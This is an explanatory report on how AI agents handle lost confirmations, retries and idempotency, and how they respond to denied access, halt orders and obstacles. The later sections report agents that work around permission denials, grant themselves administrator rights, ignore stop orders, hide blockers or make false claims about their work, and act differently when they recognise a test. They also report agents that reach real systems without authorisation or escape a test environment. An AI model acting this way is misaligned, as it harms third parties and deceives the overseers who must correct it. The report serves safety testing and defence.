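Suppose an AI agent updates a customer's support ticket and the confirmation never arrives. The agent can't tell whether the ticket system failed before making the change, is still working on it, or made it and lost the reply. It can send the update again, assume the first one worked, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. The table shows how many times the ticket system makes the change.

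| Agent's choice | First request failed | First request still running | Change made, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Assume success | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report the doubt | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When an agent is interrupted during an update, assuming success and stopping produce the same numbers but do different harm. If the agent wrongly assumes success, nobody knows that the update is missing, whereas if it stops, somebody has to check and often finds that the update went through.

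The agent could also try to undo the action, but Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that this is also risky. For example, the agent might refund a payment that never went through.

### Remedies from payments and databases

Payment companies solved much of this problem before AI agents existed. A shop that charges a card through Stripe can attach an idempotency key, a label that identifies the request. If the shop sends the same key again with the same details, Stripe returns the original result without charging the card again, and if the details differ, Stripe rejects the request. In all three columns of the table, retrying with such a key results in exactly one change.

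Databases write each intended change to a log before making it, so that after a crash they can identify what was unfinished. For long jobs that span several systems, engineers sometimes pair each step with another that reverses it.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, combined a key with a log in software that carries out an agent's actions, then injected faults into it. For the ticket update, the full version works as follows:

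1. Check that the agent has authority to update the ticket, and stop if it doesn't.
2. Write the intended action in an action ledger, a lasting record kept outside the model, and mark it as in flight.
3. Send the update with a key computed from the action's identifier and contents. A retry of the same action carries the same key.
4. The ticket system stores the key. If the key arrives again, the system makes no second change.
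5. Save a sealed record of the result as evidence, then mark the action as complete in the ledger.

After a crash, the ledger shows which actions had started but not finished. The software then tries to determine what happened to each one, a process called reconciliation. It looks for saved evidence and, if there is none, queries the ticket system to check whether the change was made. If the ticket system doesn't show whether it was, the action stays unresolved.

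### Ten faults and seven versions

Xu compared the full version with six others. Three were simpler and had neither the action ledger nor the keys, and the other three each lacked one part of the full design. The ten types of fault were crashes at three points around the action, a lost or late reply, invalid authority, failures in writing the evidence or the ledger, a pause, a repeated request and tampering with the evidence. A separate database recorded every change the target actually made, so the test did not depend on the ledger being correct.

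There were 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the counts in the table are identical for both. An orphaned effect is a change that the target made but the ledger never recorded as finished. The totals differ because each measure applies only to certain faults.

| Outcome | Each simpler version | Full version | Without the ledger | Without reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated effects | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 200 |
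| Orphaned effects | 100 of 100 | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 | 100 of 100 |
| Outcome left ambiguous | 34 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The simpler versions had nothing to stop a duplicate, so their design partly explains their results. The versions with a part removed are more informative. Without reconciliation, the keys still prevented every duplicate, but after a crash just after the change, the software could never determine whether the change had happened. The payment company with 14,000 half-settled transactions had much the same problem. Without the ledger, the software recovered correctly in 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version. The version without the ledger lacked four related functions, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

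Whether an action was repeated also depended on its kind. In a later set of trials with lost or late replies, each simpler version repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 all changed the status of a case, which the target allows only if the case is in the expected state, so the second request failed once the first had changed the status. Of the 66 repeated actions, 34 were ticket updates, and repeating the same update may change nothing, so the harm was probably smaller than the count suggests.

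The simplest version carried out all 100 actions for which the agent's authority was invalid. Every version that checked authority before acting blocked all 100, and the fastest of these ran as fast as the version without the check.

The rest of the protection slowed the system down. The full version ran at roughly one-seventh the speed of the simplest, completing 3 actions a second compared with about 21 on Windows, and 42 compared with 319 on Linux. It also does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and in 75 of 100 trials with a fault in writing the evidence, the action stayed unresolved. That may be sensible for a bank transfer but excessive for a support ticket.

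These results describe the software around the model, not the model's judgement. Before the trials, Xu collected 96 replies from two models for 24 invented cases, then replayed them in every trial, so no model ever reacted to a fault. The replies contained only 42 different actions, so the thousands of trials repeat a small number of situations. Xu also built the target, which honoured the keys perfectly.

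### What models do when the result is unclear

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested the models' own decisions. Nine models worked with simulated services for billing, email, tickets and similar jobs, with instructions to make every action happen exactly once. A program compared the changes that happened with those the task required. The table shows how often the six strongest models caused a duplicate.

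| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action finished but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request timed out but was still running | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these models usually checked whether the change had been made before trying again. That works if the action has finished. If it is still running, the agent finds no change and sends a second request, and both take effect. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success, so only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the action from being repeated.

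Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. An agent that always completes its task within ten minutes whenever its first request is lost must resend the request within those ten minutes. If the first request is instead delayed by more than ten minutes, the agent can't tell that it wasn't lost before the time comes to retry. The agent therefore resends it, and both requests eventually take effect.

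Waiting works reliably only if the maximum delay of a request is known. When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right. Idempotency keys worked better, reducing the share of runs in which four models caused duplicates from 28% with the original services to 4% after Li changed every service to accept keys. The agents attached the keys in 98% of runs without any instruction beyond the tool's description.

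Being able to check whether an interrupted action had gone through sometimes made agents more likely to duplicate it. They duplicated about 30% of the actions they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. With no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation but might not in practice.

When told to act exactly once, six models caused duplicates in 12% of runs where checking could have shown whether the action had already gone through. When Li removed that instruction, the rate rose to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models, so models may be less careful in ordinary use than the first figure suggests. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

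Sometimes the software beneath the model retries a call automatically, so the retry is not the model's decision. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with two small Llama models. The agents completed 83.5% of their tasks when there was no fault. When a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials in which they had succeeded at the same task without the fault. Automatic retries caused duplicate actions in 53% of trials. Adding a key to every call reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services recognised keys.

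### Keys that tools ignore and agents change

Few tools declare support for idempotency keys in a way that any agent can use. Trofimov and Novikov examined the labels on 98,291 tools whose servers appear in the official MCP registry. The standard labels let a server declare that repeating a call is safe, but they have no place for a key, a way to check whether an earlier call took effect, or a way to undo it. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47% of the rest had no labels. Some tools may handle repeated calls safely without declaring it, but an agent can't rely on undeclared protection.

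Database remedies don't carry over easily to AI agents, mainly because an agent and an outside tool share no recovery procedure. When a database loses contact in the middle of a shared transaction, it follows a procedure that eventually settles the outcome. An agent that loses contact with a tool may not know whether its action went through until the tool offers some way to find out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has added an experimental feature that gives the caller a reference number for checking on a long job, but the reply that carries the number can also be lost.

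A tool that uses idempotency keys to prevent duplicates can't do so if the key changes between attempts. In Li's tests, agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. In two cases an agent invented a new key for the retry, and the action was duplicated both times.

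A few words in the prompt can mislead a model about which key to use. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models a timed-out call with its valid key and, in some versions, a second, useless key. When the prompt called the useless key an "Alternative key string", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key only 10 times, chose the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose correctly. The models ran with reasoning turned off, and the test doesn't measure how often stray keys occur in real use.

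Restarting an agent from a saved point is riskier than replaying an identical request, because the model writes the request again and may change it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated bank that recognised duplicate transfers by a reference number the agent generated. After each of ten restarts, the agent generated a new number and the bank made the transfer twice. The bank made no duplicate transfers in ten runs without a restart. Xu's experiment could not have revealed this problem because it replayed identical requests.

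Ordinary software can create the key, but it must decide which requests count as the same action. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to a fixed period. If the agent asks again after that period, the request gets a new key, so the action may be repeated. If a customer wants two identical payments within one period, both get the same key and the second payment never happens. Giving each intended action its own identifier, as in Xu's design, avoids both problems, provided the software can match a rewritten request to the original.

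Mansoor and colleagues' method checks whether an interrupted change took effect before retrying it, and it greatly reduced duplicates. But they tested only one small model, and they told the comparison agent to retry without checking. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help models that already check for themselves.

### One approval, two actions

A retry can also let an agent use one permission twice. Suppose a user approves a single transfer of $500, and the permission system gives the agent a token, a digital pass that works once. The transfer goes through, but the confirmation is lost, so the agent asks to make the transfer again. The permission system would reject the old token, but it issues a new one under the same approval, and the bank sends another $500.

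*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents repeated their request in 39.8% of 10,152 simulated runs with high-risk actions and uncertain results, and in 58% of the runs with a lost confirmation. A system that tracked only tokens issued a new token for every repeated request. The paper proposes a lasting record of each approval, which states who approved which action and how many times it may happen. Every repeated request maps to that record and its single idempotency key. In the tests, no action exceeded its approval as long as the target honoured the key, but duplicates returned when the target ignored it.

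Agent frameworks can cause the same problem even when the model makes no mistake. Many save an agent's progress so that it can pause for a person's approval or continue after a crash. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five frameworks, mostly without a language model. CrewAI ran completed steps again, contrary to its documentation, and LangGraph repeated recorded work after a forced shutdown. When several processes resumed from one approval at the same moment, all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before acting, so that only the first could go ahead.

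An approval may also lapse while an action is waiting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), gives the example of a queued message whose sender has since lost approval to send it. With a lasting approval record, withdrawing approval stops an action only if it hasn't started. Otherwise, recovery retries the request with the same key. The key prevents a duplicate, but if the first request never reached the bank, the retry makes a transfer that the user has since cancelled. It would be safer to ask the bank first whether it received the request, and to resend it only if it didn't and the approval still stands.

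## AI agents that are denied access or meet an obstacle

If a user withdraws an approval, the agent's next request should fail with a message such as "permission denied". This looks much like the error from a crashed server, because in both cases a tool call returns a message instead of a result. A crash is a fault, so the agent can reasonably retry or find another route to the same data. But a refusal usually means that the access control is working, and the correct response is to stop and report it. An agent that gets round the refusal has failed, even if it finishes the task.

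Suppose a customer asks the online shop's agent why a refund is late, and the payment system denies the agent access to the records. The agent could respond in five ways.

| Outcome | Example | What the shop's staff learn |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports | Explains that the payment system refused access | The question is still open, and why |
| Asks | Requests permission and waits | The same, and they can decide whether to grant it |
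| Stops silently | Ends without an answer or an explanation | The question is still open, but not why |
| Claims success | Invents a reason for the delay | Nothing, because the task looks finished |
| Works around the restriction | Reads the records with a password it found in a file | Only what the agent mentions |

A benchmark that counts finished tasks would give an agent credit for working around a denial of access, and perhaps for making up an explanation if the grader reads only the final answer. A test of how agents handle denied access therefore needs separate scores for whether the agent stayed within its permissions and whether it described the denial accurately. An agent that reads forbidden records has done harm even if it reports what it did, but staff can respond much sooner than if it had said nothing.

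The test also needs obstacles that the agent is allowed to work around, such as a file that has moved to another folder. Otherwise an agent that gave up at every error would get a perfect score.

### A notice asking agents to leave

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how agents respond to the mildest kind of refusal, a polite request. In the June 2026 experiment, an agent had to log in to a server and report how full its disk was. The server displayed a notice saying that automated access to this production system was forbidden, and that any AI agent should disconnect and tell its operator. Nothing enforced the notice, and the agent's credentials worked. Websites make similar requests through robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Checking disk space is harmless, so the notice was the only reason to stop.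 The control runs omitted the notice.

Some agents received only the task, while others also read that the server's owner had authorised the check. A larger trial then tested more models without the authorisation. The table shows how often each system withdrew after seeing the notice.

| System | Task only | Task and authorisation | Larger trial, task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 15 of 20 |
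| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 11 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 0 of 3 |

Without the notice, agents in the larger trial completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice caused the withdrawals. GPT-4o's two results are compatible, since a model that withdraws in 75% of runs has a 24% chance of withdrawing in five runs out of five. The table includes only three Llama runs because in the other 17 the model mostly produced garbled output and never registered the notice, so its result reflects trouble with the task more than disobedience.

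It is debatable which agents handled the authorisation correctly. If the owner had approved the check, GPT-4o was right to go ahead and the other two turned down a legitimate request. But the approval was only a sentence in the prompt, which anyone could have written, and Claude Code treated the server's notice as more authoritative. Asking the operator would have been sensible in either case.

Claude Code logged in and checked the disk in a single step, so it received the notice and the answer together. It then stopped and reported the conflict. A program that counted commands would have recorded a violation, so Munirathinam judged the agents by what they did after reading the notice.

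The larger trial included two milder notices, a request to slow down and a warning. No agent withdrew in the 176 runs where it saw one of these, so the agents were not leaving whenever they saw a notice. But the request to slow down had no measurable effect, and no agent passed the warning on to its operator.

The tested models include GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which date from 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the large differences between models are a good reason to test each new one.

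### Telling a working agent to stop

Munirathinam also ordered GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to halt partway through a job, which was to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs. The order came after the first or second command, and in all 40 runs the models carried on to the end.

When the order appeared in the output of a command, none of 20 agents mentioned it. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, all 20 did, but they still finished the job first. Woo and colleagues had found that moving an error message could change what a model did next, but here better placement changed only whether the agents mentioned the order.

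Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, even though the order was in the command's output. Of the four models that reliably saw the notice at login, Gemini had been the least likely to withdraw. A test at the start of a task may therefore poorly predict whether an agent will stop halfway through.

Ordinary code can enforce a halt order. Munirathinam added a program that read every tool result and ended the agent's loop when it found a halt order. On a simpler task with six models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, the program stopped all 120 runs. Without it, the models stopped in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. The perfect score is expected, because the program doesn't rely on the model to stop. Like the authority checks outside the model in Xu's experiment, it works with any model, but only for actions that pass through it. A sudden stop can also leave a payment or update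 half finished.

### Permission errors and missing files

Most obstacles come without a notice saying what an agent should do. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) injected seven ordinary errors into agents' work, including missing files, files the agent had no permission to read, web pages that didn't exist and sites that limited the number of requests. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with a small pilot on Claude, and ran the same tasks without the errors for comparison.

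In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent did something the researchers rated a medium or severe safety problem. Agents searched through unrelated files, weakened security settings, contacted outsiders or made false claims about their work. They did not tell the user about half of this behaviour. Giving the models more time to reason did not reduce it.

The framework strongly affected how agents behaved. When GPT-5 met a permission error on a file it had to summarise, it gave itself administrator rights in 14 of 18 runs with Magentic-One, 6 of 18 with Codex, and 1 of 18 with each of two other frameworks. A company that tests a model in one framework and deploys it in another could easily misjudge its behaviour.

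The 65% figure depends on which behavior the researchers counted as unacceptable. In the permission test, the computer granted administrator rights without a password and the user had asked for a summary of the restricted file, so some users would have wanted the agent to continue. Language models also did much of the grading, following rules that the researchers had reviewed. These doubts matter less for the comparison between frameworks, which used the same model, task and grading rules.

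### Four ways to handle a denial

Developers can also decide in advance what should happen when an agent is denied access. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system that treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work, since the agent may simply have tried something the user hasn't approved yet.

Each permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for January. When the agent makes a call, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. If any are left over, it blocks the call. For example, an agent with permission to read the calendar for January might request all events from 1 January to 15 February. The agent lacks permission for February, so AC4A blocks the whole request and shows the user what is missing. AC4A has four modes that determine what happens next.

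| Mode | Response to a denial | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission | The user has to write or select it |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the forbidden resource, or asks how to proceed | The alternative may not do what the user wanted |
| Infer | A language model drafts the permission and the user approves it | The draft may allow too much, and the user may not notice |
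| YOLO | A language model drafts and grants the permission, and the agent retries until the call succeeds | The denial no longer protects anything |

Skip shows why a test must record which data the agent reached. If the shop's agent can't read a customer's payment records, it may still legitimately explain the general refund policy, but reading the same records through another account would defeat the restriction. A grader who saw only that the agent had switched tools could consider both to be workarounds.

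The modes are instructions in the agent's prompt, and a model may not follow them. In the first three modes this does limited harm, because separate code still blocks the call until the user grants permission. Infer and YOLO have another weakness, since an attacker could hide text in a web page or message that causes the language model to draft a broader permission. Sharma and Grossman call YOLO "not secure at all" apart from its log, and recommend it only for experiments or when a later audit is enough. In an experiment, the log would show how often an agent would have gone ahead if nobody had been there to refuse.

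### Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI

Agents have also worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form they should have left alone, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

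Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. In these cases, when Claude couldn't complete a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly. But it acknowledges that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so clearer test instructions would not solve the problem in ordinary use.

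Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. The report therefore shows that current agents behave this way during ordinary work, but not how often.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares the two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem as "blocker deception".

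A single score could have hidden this change, because the models improved on actions but got worse on reporting. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Zhu's alert about unreliable tools had a similar benefit. But a company that uses GPT-6.2 in its own software doesn't automatically get the Codex instructions, so it would need to repeat the test on that software.

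### Models that recognise a test

An AI agent, unlike a server, might behave better when it detects a fault-injection experiment. Anthropic once told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. If other models do the same, a simulated denial of access will make them look safer than they are.

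Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The drop in improper actions may therefore be partly a response to being tested. The rise in obstacles that the model didn't mention is harder to explain that way, since a model that recognised a test of its honesty would presumably report more.

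Injected faults can easily look artificial. A simulated office may contain only the files that the task needs, so a forbidden folder among them looks suspicious. In Munirathinam's experiment, the agents used an account called "recuse-demo", which also appeared whenever they listed the running programs. The name may have been a hint, although it did not make GPT-4o stop halfway through.

Experimenters can copy real tasks and error messages, and check the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also run the same task in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with subtle signs, and compare the results. A large difference would show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, but a small one would be less informative because the model might have recognised both versions.

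Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. The mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and still took offensive actions.

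### Tests that reach real systems

Connecting a test to the internet can make it more realistic, but an agent that works around a restriction can then affect people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's four incidents came from an accidental connection, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

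The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately turned on internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

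*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 that was meant to be closed. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

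Those were all cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, but a harmless task can go wrong too. In a trial run for *Agent Meltdowns*, an agent looked for a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. It found the researcher's public code collection, then downloaded and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known set of questions for testing AI safety, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. Jha and colleagues removed the website from the study. In the main experiment, they used copies of researchers' pages inside the test environment but left the rest of the internet accessible.

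After its October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked reliably. Rijo says the new tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and future workarounds may differ from them.

A safe test of a blocked agent needs several protections, because any one of them may fail:

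- **A closed network.** Software outside the agent should block every outside connection, and engineers should try to reach the internet from inside before the test begins. A sentence in the prompt is no substitute, as Anthropic's incidents showed.
- **Artificial targets and credentials.** Passwords should work only inside the test, and invented companies need web addresses that can't belong to anyone real.
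- **A written scope.** The experimenters should define which systems the agent may touch, what it may do there and which actions count as a violation. They can give some agents the full rules and others a vaguer request, since real users are often vague, but the network should enforce the same limits on both.
- **A stop before the action.** ChAP could end an experiment after a few failed video starts, but nobody can recall a form that an agent has submitted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape and unexpected internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
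- **Someone with authority to stop the test.** Perez argues that a stop button is not enough unless people have also settled who may press it and what evidence justifies doing so. Outsiders need a way to identify the source too, which Hugging Face did not have.
- **A review of the transcripts, including those of successful runs.** Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which models had internet access. One of those contained the fourth incident. A later search covered 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

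These limits reduce the blast radius but make the test less realistic. A copied website can return a refusal and record what the agent does next, but it can't reproduce every page, login and search engine that an agent might use to get round the refusal. Experimenters can add more copied sites as they learn which routes agents try. If they let the agent connect to real sites instead, they should allow only those whose owners have agreed to the test.
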